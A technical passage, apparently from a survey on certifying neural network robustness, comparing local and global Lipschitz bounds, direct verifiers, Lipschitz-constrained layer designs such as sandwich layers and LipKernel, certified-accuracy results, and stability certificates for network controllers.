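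*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* correctly takes the smallest and largest derivative as the slope bounds, but two of its printed formulas for them are wrong. For tanh on a range [a, b], it gives the largest slope as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)), which fails when the range contains zero. On [−1, 1] the formula gives 0.42, but tanh has slope 1 at zero. ELU equals v for positive inputs and γ(eᵛ − 1) for negative ones, so its slope on the negative side is γeᵛ, but the printed formula uses the constant γ. With the usual γ = 1, every neuron would then have slope 1 and the bound would not depend on the radius. The reported bounds for ELU networks on MNIST do change with the radius, so the code probably follows the general rule.

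### Results on random networks

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on random networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs, using a ball of radius 1 around one fixed input. They scaled each weight matrix to a spectral norm between 0.8 and 2.5. The table shows results for ELU networks with 60 neurons per hidden layer, with run times on a 12-core laptop in brackets. The "joint global" column gives results from Pauli and colleagues' layer-by-layer program, which solves for all its unknowns together.

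| Layers | Product bound | Joint global | ECLipsE, global | Acc, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50,682 | 0.577 (127 s) | 3.21 (57 s) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ (127 s) |
| 40 | 306,544 | 0.078 (454 s) | 0.734 (83 s) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ (100 s) |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 5.32 (634 s) | 71.6 (122 s) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ (159 s) |
| 60 | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.41 (570 s) | 99.6 (221 s) | 55.2 (285 s) |
| 70 | 7.4 × 10¹³ | 201 (563 s) | 9,118 (164 s) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ (131 s) |

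On four of these networks, the local bound is more than 200,000 times smaller than the joint global bound. On the 60-layer network it is 16 times larger, even though the local constant cannot exceed the global one. The global bound also holds inside the ball, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the smaller.

A local bound can be larger than a global one because the algorithm fixes the multipliers one layer at a time. On 20 smaller ReLU networks, with 5 to 25 layers and 10 to 60 neurons per layer, Acc's local bound was larger than LipSDP-Neuron's global bound in 11 cases. Choosing the multipliers sequentially increases the bound much more here than in the earlier tests of ECLipsE, where the increase was about 1% at most. On these 20 networks, ECLipsE's global bound exceeds LipSDP-Neuron's by 20% to 40% at 5 layers and is 4 to 9 times as large at 25 layers.

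A joint choice can gain much more on the new networks than on the earlier ones. At 20 layers, LipSDP-Neuron's bound was 62% to 80% of the product bound on the earlier networks, but less than 0.1% on the new ones. The result on the new networks depends much more on how distant layers align, and an algorithm that accounts for only the next weight matrix misses part of this effect.

The closed-form variant is fast but gains little from the local information. For a network with 60 layers of 100 neurons, it takes 2 seconds, compared with 277 for Fast and 1,109 for Acc. Its bound of 2.2 million is only 7% below the global bound from ECLipsE-Fast, while Acc's bound is 6,496.

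### What happens as the ball shrinks

A further experiment varied the radius of the ball for networks with 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLU activations, which have slope 0.01 for negative inputs. The last row gives the norm of the Jacobian at the centre of the ball.

| Radius | 5 layers, Acc | 5 layers, CF | 30 layers, Acc | 60 layers, Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
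| 1 | 9.18 | 20.7 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 15.2 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 11.5 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 10.9 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.0022 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Jacobian norm | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

When the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25, the bound for the deep networks falls by a factor of about 10⁷ with 30 layers and 3 × 10¹⁶ with 60. The drop is this large because uncertainty compounds from layer to layer in this method. If a few neurons in an early layer might switch, the ranges in the next layer widen, so more neurons there might switch, and so on to the output. Once the early neurons are fixed, the ranges in later layers narrow and fewer neurons there might switch.

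The Jacobian norm at the centre is a lower limit on the local Lipschitz constant, so an upper bound that equals it is exact for that ball. This is a useful check, but it gives little evidence of how tight the bound is on larger balls. A leaky ReLU network is linear around almost every input if the ball is small enough, and any method that recognises fixed neurons should find the exact constant there. At radius 1, the five-layer network's true constant lies between 0.235 and 9.18. The gap may come from a loose bound or from the network being steeper away from the centre.

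For the 30-layer network, the bound rises slightly when the radius falls from 1/125 to 1/625. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* proves that narrower slope intervals never worsen the bound when the multipliers are optimised jointly, but the proof doesn't cover multipliers chosen in sequence. The closed-form variant's bound stays far above the Jacobian norm even at the smallest radius. Merging affine layers would make this bound exact once no neuron could switch, so either some neurons could still switch at that radius or these runs didn't merge the layers.

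### Certified radii on MNIST

A local bound is valid only inside its own ball, so it cannot certify a radius larger than the ball's. If L_r is the bound for a ball of radius r, the certified radius is the smaller of r and margin/(√2 L_r). Increasing r raises the first term but loosens the bound, which lowers the second, so one tries several values of r and keeps the largest certified radius.

Xu and Sivaranjani did this for a network with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, trained with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian and at least 98% accurate. They ran Fast at eight radii from 1/2 to 1/256 on 20 random test images. The mean certified radius was 0.0122, compared with 0.0020 from the product bound of 236.

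Local information accounts for less than half of this sixfold gain. At radius 1/2, all 20 images get the same bound, 59.96, so the bound no longer depends on the image. That bound alone would give a mean certified radius of 0.0079, almost four times the product bound's. Using smaller balls increases the mean by a further factor of 1.56. Five images have a certified radius of exactly 1/64, the radius of the ball, so a finer search between 1/64 and 1/32 would probably increase the mean a little.

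A perturbation of length 0.0122, the mean certified radius, changes each pixel by about a ninth of one brightness step when spread evenly over all 784 pixels. The network appears to be robust to much larger perturbations. It failed on 4.25% of the test set under a projected gradient attack of length 0.5, about 40 times the mean certified radius, compared with 1.87% under an attack of length 1/256. An ordinarily trained network of the same size failed on 9.65% at length 0.5 and had higher local Lipschitz bounds at every radius.

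### Verifying the prediction directly

A direct verifier skips the Lipschitz constant and tries to prove that the margin stays positive throughout the region. Suppose the margin depends on a single input x, with the original image at x = 0:

g(x) = 0.3 + 2 · ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

The margin g is 0.3 for negative x, rises to 1.3 at x = 0.5 and stays there, so the prediction never changes. But g has slope 2 between 0 and 0.5, and a Lipschitz certificate must allow for the margin falling as fast as it can rise. Even with the exact constant, it therefore certifies a radius of only 0.3/2 = 0.15 around x = 0. Computing the constant over a smaller ball does not help, because every ball around 0 includes part of the steep section.

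Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron that might switch between two straight lines. If the value v entering a ReLU neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line connects (l, 0) with (u, u), and the lower line is av for any a between 0 and 1. To bound g from below for |x| ≤ 1, we use the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second:

g(x) ≥ 0.3 + 2ax − ½(x + 1).

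The best choice, a = ¼, gives only g ≥ −0.2, which does not prove that g is positive. Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases where a neuron is on or off. If the first neuron is off, x is negative and g = 0.3. If it is on, the second neuron's range narrows to [−0.5, 0.5], and its new upper line gives g ≥ 0.3 + x. In both cases g is positive, so one split proves the prediction for every x between −1 and 1. A ReLU network has finitely many on-off patterns, so repeated splitting eventually resolves every case, but the number of cases can double with each neuron.

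The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these two steps. It chooses the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, jointly optimising the bounds on the hidden layers and the output. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bound. For smaller networks, it uses mixed integer programming.

Semidefinite programs can also verify predictions directly. DeepSDP is related to LipSDP but works with the neurons' values instead of their differences. A ReLU with input v and output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0. The basic relaxation treats the network's input and the neurons' outputs as random quantities and requires these relations to hold only on average. For g, suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the first neuron's output is 0 in both cases, and the second's is 0.809 when x is 1 and −0.191 when x is −1. No actual input produces these values, but they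 satisfy the relations on average and give an average margin of −0.32.

The basic program therefore gives a weaker result here than the linear bounds do before splitting. Adding either each neuron's range or the couplings between neurons that are valid for a single input rules out this combination. Solving such a program for every image takes a lot of computation, because its matrix has at least as many rows as the network has neurons.

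### Results from the verification competition

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with techniques from logical satisfiability solving, while PyRAT propagates sets of possible values through the network.

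The problems included CIFAR-100 image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and an ImageNet VGG-16 network with 138 million parameters. The tools did not necessarily solve all of these problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems perturb only a single pixel.

Working in a limited region also lets a verifier bound the outputs of two small CIFAR-10 vision transformers whose attention layers have no global Lipschitz bound. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these transformers, with about 70,000 parameters each, as a benchmark. Each came with 100 images, a limit of 1/255 on the change in each input value, and a time limit of 100 seconds per image. The team had removed images whose classification a strong attack could change and those that simple bound propagation could already verify.

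None of the seven tools certifies predictions through a Lipschitz constant, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compares its method only with other Lipschitz methods. These results therefore don't show how much more certified accuracy a direct verifier would give than a Lipschitz method on the same network.

### Different norms and different costs

The results also measure perturbations differently, since the competition's robustness problems usually use the maximum norm and the certified radii above are Euclidean. For an MNIST image, a Euclidean radius of 0.0122 guarantees robustness to any change of up to 0.0122/28 = 0.00044 per pixel. Conversely, proving robustness to changes of up to 1/255 per pixel guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 1/255, or 0.0039. Either conversion makes the certificate look weak. Bound propagation can handle both norms. If the final linear bound has coefficients w, the largest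 decrease it permits is r|w| for a Euclidean ball of radius r, and ε times the sum of the absolute values in w for a maximum-norm limit of ε.

A global Lipschitz bound is computed only once, but local bounds and direct verification require a new computation for each image, and often for each radius. On a random network with 5 layers and 60 neurons per hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 3.8 seconds to compute a global bound of 0.447. Acc took 6.0 seconds to compute a local bound of 0.235 for a single input and radius. At that speed, testing eight radii for each of 10,000 images would take five and a half days on one computer. The closed-form variant would take less than an hour, but its bound for the same input and radius is 0.629, which is worse than the global bound.

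The competition limits the total time for a set of problems to six hours, which allows, for example, 3.6 minutes for each of 100 images. At that rate, 10,000 images would take 25 days. It therefore makes sense to compute a global bound first and use a local method or a direct verifier only for the images that the global bound fails to certify at the required radius.

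## Networks built to satisfy layer-wise certificates

A network can be made to satisfy a chosen bound throughout training by writing its weights as functions of free parameters, so that every setting of those parameters satisfies the layer inequalities. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the network without solving a semidefinite program. The methods described so far compute a bound only after training, so a network whose bound is too large to be useful has to be retrained.

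### Why the bound is awkward to impose on the weights

LipSDP's matrix inequality is linear only when the weights are known. During training the weights are also unknown, so the products Λ_iW_i make the inequality nonlinear. The set of weights that meet a given bound is not convex. For example, LipSDP gives the exact constant, |ab|, for f(x) = b · ReLU(ax). The pairs (a, b) = (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both meet a bound of 1, but their midpoint, (2.125, 2.125), has constant 4.52.

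Fixing the multipliers in advance makes the set convex but too small. With λ = 1 and a bound of 1, the condition on this network becomes a² + b² ≤ 2, which excludes both pairs. Treating Λ_i and the product Λ_iW_i as the unknowns instead makes the inequality linear again, but training must then keep one large matrix positive semidefinite, using projections or a barrier term. According to *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023), this becomes a major bottleneck even for networks with about 1,000 neurons.

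### Randomly projected inequalities

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* tries to make the Lipschitz constraint fast enough to compute that it can be used as a training penalty. It replaces LipSDP with one condition per layer, τ_kI − W_kᵀW_k ⪰ 0, and multiplies the values √τ_k to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. This gives the product of the layers' spectral norms, which can be looser than the LipSDP bound, although the paper presents the two as equivalent. For the weight matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), the layer-wise conditions give 4 and LipSDP gives 1.

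To save more time, the method draws a random matrix G_k with only a few columns, m, and checks

G_kᵀ(τ_kI − W_kᵀW_k)G_k ⪰ 0.

This inequality is necessary for the original one but not sufficient, because it covers only input differences that are combinations of G_k's columns. Suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs stretches one direction by 10 and maps all perpendicular directions to zero. In a random 10-dimensional subspace, unit vectors typically have a component of at most about 0.1 in that direction. The projected inequality would therefore hold with τ_k ≈ 1, although the true value is 100.

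The paper claims that ‖W_k‖ ≤ √τ_k holds with high probability and cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. That lemma applies to vectors chosen independently of the random projection, but here G_k stays fixed while training adapts W_k to it. The penalty does not measure how much W_k stretches vectors perpendicular to G_k's columns, and it may still be positive when training ends. The method is therefore a regulariser and gives no strict guarantee. Computing the spectral norms after training would provide a guarantee with little computation.

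The reported results need the same caution. On a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the method took 1,533 seconds and gave a bound of 65,464, while LipDiff took 29,648 seconds and gave a bound of 52,546. Even if the method's bound were valid, a margin of 1.4 would give a certified radius of only 0.000015.

### Layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1

The simplest parameterisation keeps every spectral norm at or below 1, a stricter version of the norm limits that Aquino and colleagues used in training. One can divide an unconstrained matrix V by its spectral norm, or construct an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. If A = V − Vᵀ, both the matrix exponential exp(A) and the Cayley transform (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ are orthogonal for every V. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) requires less computation. It divides each column of V by the square root of the sum of absolute values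 in the corresponding row of VᵀV.

The product of square orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so its norm equals the product of their norms. This is the case in which LipSDP's bound equals the product bound. A semidefinite program therefore can't improve such a network's certificate, and any loss must come from functions the network can't represent.

Araujo and colleagues (2023) derived a more flexible layer from a semidefinite condition that includes the activation function. In the form that Wang and Manchester describe, their SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) computes

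h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹φ(Wᵀx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with T ⪰ WᵀW. Let Δv = WᵀΔx, and let Δz be the difference after the activation. Expanding the square and using the condition on T gives

|Δh|² ≤ |Δx|² − 4 Σ_j Δz_j(Δv_j − Δz_j)/T_jj.

Every term in the sum is a slope inequality with multiplier 1/T_jj, so |Δh| ≤ |Δx|. With one neuron and W = T = 1, the ReLU layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. Certifying the residual connection and the activation together gives a Lipschitz bound of 1, whereas adding their separate constants would give 3. Between layers, however, the certificate for an SLL network still uses only each layer's Lipschitz bound of 1.

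### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester start from LipSDP's inequality for the whole network. They write its large matrix as PPᵀ, which is positive semidefinite for any P, and choose P so that the product has the required pattern of zeros and diagonal blocks. The result is a chain of sandwich layers,

h_out = √2 AᵀΨφ(√2 Ψ⁻¹B h_in + b),

where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. An extended Cayley transform produces such A and B from free parameters.

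To see why the layer is 1-Lipschitz, let g = BᵀΨΔz. Weighting the slope inequalities by the squares of Ψ's entries gives |ΨΔz|² ≤ √2 gᵀΔh_in. The condition on A and B gives |Δh_out|² = 2|ΨΔz|² − 2|g|². Together,

|Δh_out|² ≤ 2√2 gᵀΔh_in − 2|g|² = |Δh_in|² − |Δh_in − √2 g|² ≤ |Δh_in|².

In a chain, the matrix after one activation merges with the matrix before the next into a single ordinary weight matrix,

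W_k = 2Ψ_k⁻¹B_kA_{k−1}ᵀΨ_{k−1}.

Neighbouring weight matrices therefore share parameters. Wang and Manchester prove that a network satisfies LipSDP's inequality for a given bound if and only if its weights can be written this way.

Sandwich layers also show that whether a certificate passes on a number or a matrix depends on where one cuts the network. Between sandwich layers, the certificate uses ordinary length and the number 1. If the cut comes directly after an activation, the same length, squared, is written as ΔzᵀXΔz, with the interface matrix X = 2ΨAAᵀΨ.

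Wang and Manchester trained different networks to fit a square wave, whose jumps require steep slopes, to test how close each network could get to an imposed Lipschitz bound. With a bound of 10, the steepest slope they found was 94% of the bound for sandwich layers, 68% for SLL, 65% for orthogonal layers and 48% for AOL. With a bound of 1, the product of the sandwich network's spectral norms was 65.9, although the network was certified as 1-Lipschitz.

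### The LipKernel construction

LipKernel, by Pauli and Wang, makes every layer dissipative with the supply rate

ΔuᵀX_{k−1}Δu − ΔyᵀX_kΔy,

where Δu and Δy are the layer's input and output differences. Each layer receives a matrix L_{k−1} with X_{k−1} = L_{k−1}ᵀL_{k−1}. For a prescribed Lipschitz bound c, the chain starts with L_0 = cI. A fully connected layer with its activation is built in three steps:

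1. From free matrices Y and Z, compute M = Y − Yᵀ + ZᵀZ, then U = (I + M)⁻¹(I − M) and V = 2Z(I + M)⁻¹. These always satisfy UᵀU + VᵀV = I.
2. Choose a positive diagonal matrix Γ and set W_k = √2 Γ⁻¹VᵀL_{k−1}.
3. Pass L_k = √2 UΓ to the next layer.

With multipliers Λ_k = Γ², eliminating the input difference from the layer's matrix inequality leaves

2Γ² − 2ΓUᵀUΓ − 2ΓVᵀVΓ = 0,

so the inequality holds for every choice of Y, Z and Γ. The matrices U and V divide 2Γ² between the next interface matrix and the layer's own weights. A larger share for the weights leaves a smaller X_k, which restricts the layers that follow. For fully connected layers, this is the same parameterisation as Wang and Manchester's. The output layer has no activation and uses W_N = VᵀL_{N−1}.

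For a one-dimensional convolution, LipKernel uses the state-space form introduced earlier. The matrices A and B store past inputs and are fixed, while C and D contain the filter weights. The construction first needs a storage matrix P for the state. It sets P = T⁻¹ with

T = Σ_j A^j(BX_{k−1}⁻¹Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI)(Aᵀ)^j,

where H is free and ε is a small positive number. The sum is finite because A moves each value out of memory after a few steps. This choice makes the matrix F with block rows

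(P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB) and (−BᵀPA, X_{k−1} − BᵀPB)

positive definite. F then takes the place of X_{k−1} in the fully connected construction. Factoring it as F = L_FᵀL_F gives the filter weights (C, D) = √2 Γ⁻¹VᵀL_F, and the layer again passes on √2 UΓ.

A filter that spans two values of a single channel has A = 0 and B = 1. With X_{k−1} = 1 and HᵀH + ε = 1, we get T = 2, P = ½ and F = diag(½, ½). Choosing Γ = 1 and V = (½, ½) gives C = D = ½ and X_k = 1. This is the averaging filter from the earlier example, with the same Lipschitz bound of 1.

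For images, no general solution is known for the corresponding two-dimensional equation, but one of the two states of a finite filter evolves independently of the other. Pauli and Wang therefore construct the storage matrix for that state first, then use it to construct the storage matrix for the other. They leave all rows of the filter except one as free parameters and compute the last row from them. They also choose Γ large enough to make a certain matrix diagonally dominant, which keeps it positive definite. Diagonal dominance is sufficient but not necessary for this, so for images the parameterisation can miss filters that satisfy the layer inequality.

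After training, LipKernel's filters work as standard convolutions, while convolutional sandwich layers and the orthogonal layers in Pauli and Wang's comparison work in the frequency domain. On a laptop, LipKernel layers took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds, and the other two took from around 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds. Part of this gap is avoidable because the constrained matrices can be computed once and stored, as Brau and colleagues point out, but the other two layers would still need Fourier transforms.

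### Are dissipative layers more expressive?

In a small ReLU or tanh network, layers that together certify a Lipschitz bound of 1 can fit a function better than layers that are each 1-Lipschitz. Pauli and Wang's example is the network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, which approximates the cosine and was the earlier counterexample to LipSDP-Network. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the interface matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and multipliers of 1 certify a bound of 1. Dividing each weight matrix by √2 makes both layers 1-Lipschitz but worsens the fit, even with adjusted biases. At x = 0 and x = π/2, where the cosine is 1 and 0, the original network gives 1.02 and −0.03, and the rescaled one gives 0.76 and 0.41.

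More neurons wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a network has one input, one output and one hidden layer of any width, with incoming weights a_i and outgoing weights c_i. Neurons with a positive product a_ic_i can only make the output f rise as the input increases, and the others can only make it fall. If both weight matrices have norm at most 1, then Σ|a_ic_i| ≤ 1, so the steepest upward and downward slopes add to at most 1. The slope of a symmetric bump therefore can't exceed ½, while the cosine reaches slope 1.

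Pauli and Wang trained small convolutional networks on MNIST to test whether this flexibility helps in classification. The table gives accuracy on unperturbed images and certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Network and imposed bound | Layers | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling, 1 | Orthogonal | 94.6 | 92.9 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
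| | Sandwich | 97.3 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| | LipKernel | 96.6 | 95.6 | 94.3 | 92.6 |
| No pooling, 4 | Orthogonal | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 88.6 |
| | Sandwich | 99.3 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| | LipKernel | 98.9 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Average pooling, 1 | AOL | 88.7 | 85.5 | 81.7 | 77.2 |
| | LipKernel | 91.7 | 88.0 | 83.1 | 77.3 |
| Average pooling, 2 | AOL | 93.0 | 89.9 | 85.9 | 80.4 |
| | LipKernel | 94.9 | 91.1 | 85.4 | 77.8 |

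Without pooling, both kinds of dissipative layer outperform orthogonal layers, and the gains are larger at the tight bound of 1. LipKernel is slightly less accurate than sandwich layers throughout. With pooling and a bound of 2, AOL has higher certified accuracy than LipKernel at the two larger radii, even though it constrains each layer separately. Pauli and Wang therefore overstate the certified results when they conclude that LipKernel is significantly more robust than AOL at bounds of 1 and 2.

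On CIFAR-100, Wang and Manchester compared orthogonal and sandwich layers in the same architecture with 12 million parameters. Sandwich layers raised clean accuracy from 51.1% to 56.5%, and uncertified accuracy under attacks of length 72/255 from 33.0% to 38.6%.

The comparison with SLL on certified accuracy is mixed. At radius 36/255 on CIFAR-100, a sandwich network with 26 million parameters reached 35.3%, an SLL network with 41 million reached 34.7%, and an SLL network with 236 million reached 36.5%. At the two larger radii, both SLL networks beat the sandwich network. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters reached 24.7% at radius 36/255, compared with 23.0% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion.

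### The highest certified accuracies

The best published results come from a network whose certificate uses only a Lipschitz bound of 1 for each layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses square orthogonal matrices and replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some channels by one pixel and leave vector lengths unchanged. Its activation function takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels.

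The optimiser updates each orthogonal matrix directly instead of computing it from free parameters. It multiplies the matrix by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ. The exact exponential is orthogonal, so the product is too. Hu and colleagues usually approximate the exponential with the first few terms of its series, then remove the accumulated error with a singular value decomposition after every pass through the training data. They trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

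| Dataset | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

A separate ImageNet network, trained for larger perturbations, has 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 41.0% clean accuracy. The earlier network in Hu and colleagues' comparison certified 14.2% at that radius. At radius 36/255, they report an improvement of 3 percentage points over earlier work. That comparison excludes the version of BRONet, an earlier orthogonal network, that was trained with extra generated images. That version reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters, only half a point less than LipNeXt.

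These guarantees also depend on the arithmetic. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout the calculation. They describe a formal check of GloRo, a training method that estimates spectral norms. The check found flaws in GloRo's reference code that let a model count as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, despite adversarial examples within that radius.

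### Interface, width, data or loss?

LipNeXt's success doesn't contradict the cosine example, because the limit in that example applies to layers with activation slopes between 0 and 1 and no residual connection. An absolute-value activation has slopes of −1 and 1, so even one neuron can rise and fall at the full rate. A residual connection achieves the same in SLL. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region. A matrix-valued interface is therefore one of several ways to recover the expressiveness that plain ReLU layers lose under norm limits.

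The effect of the training data is easier to isolate. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, adding images from a diffusion model to the training set raises the certified accuracy of a 68-million-parameter BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3%. Hu and colleagues also reproduce a comparison by Lai and colleagues (2025) of seven layer types trained with such images, in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, where certified accuracy at the same radius ranges from 76.4% to 78.3%. The choice among these layers changes certified accuracy by about two points, while the extra data changes it by almost eight. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%.

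Widening a network raises its certified accuracy if there is enough data. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raises LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.2% to 81.7% at radius 36/255. Without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters lowers it from 45.9% to 43.3% at radius 108/255, but raises it at the smallest radius. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raises certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

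The loss function determines which radius the network is trained for. An image is certified at radius ε if its margin exceeds √2Lε, but ordinary cross-entropy doesn't target that margin. A common remedy is to subtract √2Lε from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so that training keeps enlarging the margins that are still too small. Adjusting the temperature, another parameter, can raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy. The AOL network in Hu and colleagues' comparison shows this pattern. Without generated images, it certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, more than LipNeXt, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

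The evidence for matrix-valued interfaces comes mainly from small networks and tight bounds. On CIFAR-100, the sandwich network certifies 35.3% at radius 36/255, and an orthogonal network of similar size certifies 34.8%. At 108/255 the gap is wider, with 20.3% for the sandwich network and 15.8% for the orthogonal one, but the two networks also differ in architecture and training. Lai and colleagues' comparison includes neither sandwich layers nor LipKernel, so it remains unknown how much a matrix-valued interface would add to a large network trained with the same data and loss.

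## Certifying a system that contains a neural network

When a neural network controls a physical system, its output changes the system's state, which becomes the network's next input. Small differences can grow from one time step to the next in this feedback loop, so a certificate has to cover the network together with the system it controls, called the plant. The certificate usually has to prove stability, meaning that trajectories approach an equilibrium or at least approach each other.

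### The small-gain test

The simplest stability test uses only the network's Lipschitz bound and the plant's gain. The gain here is the largest ratio of the difference between two output signals to the difference between the corresponding inputs, with each difference totaled over all time steps. If the product of the bound and the gain is below 1, any two trajectories converge. For example, if the product is 0.8, the total difference D between two trajectories satisfies D ≤ 0.8D + c, where c depends on how far apart they start. So D ≤ 5c, and because this total is finite over infinitely many steps, the difference at each step must shrink to zero.

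The test can fail on loops that are clearly stable. Consider

x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.8φ(x),

where x⁺ is the state at the next step and φ, a function with slopes between 0 and 1, stands in for the network. To find the plant's gain, replace φ(x) by an independent signal w. If w stays at 1, x settles at −1.6. The plant amplifies no other signal by more, so its gain is 1.6. The Lipschitz bound of φ is 1, the product is 1.6, and the test fails. But if φ has slope s between two states, their difference changes by the factor 0.5 − 0.8s, which lies between −0.3 and 0.5. The difference at least halves at every step.

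The test fails because the gain is the same whether the feedback is added or subtracted. The loop x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.8φ(x) has the same plant gain, and with φ(x) = x, differences between its trajectories grow by 30% per step. The small-gain limit is exact for this loop, where differences shrink as long as the slopes of φ stay below 1/1.6 = 0.625. With a minus sign, slopes up to 1.875 would be safe, which is three times the limit.

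### Keeping the sign of the feedback

The slope inequality retains the information that the gain discards. Let Δw be the difference in φ(x). With multiplier 0.4,

0.25Δx² − (Δx⁺)² = 2 · 0.4 · Δw(Δx − Δw) + 0.16Δw².

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so |Δx⁺| ≤ 0.5|Δx|, which is the exact contraction rate.

The matrix conditions show where the sign enters. Write the plant as x⁺ = ax + bw and use the storage function PΔx². For a network with Lipschitz bound L, the small-gain test requires the matrix with rows

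(a²P − P + 1, abP) and (abP, b²P − 1/L²)

to be negative definite. Reversing the sign of b only reverses the sign of the off-diagonal entries, which doesn't affect definiteness. With the slope inequality, the rows become

(a²P − P, abP + λ) and (abP + λ, b²P − 2λ).

For P = 1 and λ = 0.4, the off-diagonal entry is 0 if b = −0.8 and 0.8 if b = 0.8. The matrix is negative definite only in the first case.

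The inequality Δw(Δx − Δw) ≥ 0 is also the dissipativity condition with passivity indices δ = 1 and ν = 0. These indices cannot improve a Lipschitz bound, but they are enough to prove this loop stable, because the stability of a feedback loop depends on whether the output pushes the state back or further away.

### Network and plant in one matrix inequality

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, put every neuron and the plant into one linear matrix inequality. They assume that the loop has an equilibrium and measure the distance from it with a quadratic storage function V. The inequality requires

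V(x⁺) − V(x) + (weighted neuron inequalities) < 0

for all nonzero combinations of deviations in the plant's state and the neurons' outputs. Each neuron has its own multiplier, as in LipSDP-Neuron, and a solution proves that V falls at every step.

The neuron inequalities compare each neuron with its own value at the equilibrium, so the proof concerns convergence to that point, not convergence between arbitrary trajectories. They also hold only in a limited region, which is essential if the plant is unstable without its controller. Take

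x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x).

The slopes of tanh lie between 0 and 1 over all inputs. With slope 0 the state would grow by 20% per step, so no certificate based on that interval can succeed. For |x| ≤ 2, tanh(x) lies between 0.482x and x, and the state shrinks to between 40% and 81% of its previous value at each step. The same argument works for starting points up to |x| ≈ 3.997, where x⁺ = x. The state diverges beyond that point, so in this example the argument covers the entire region of attraction, the set of starting points from which the loop returns to equilibrium.

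For a real network, Yin and colleagues assume a range for the inputs to the first layer and propagate it through the network to get a range for every neuron. A second set of matrix inequalities keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the assumed range, so a trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it. A narrow range gives tighter neuron inequalities but confines the ellipsoid to a smaller region, so they recommend trying several widths and keeping the largest ellipsoid.

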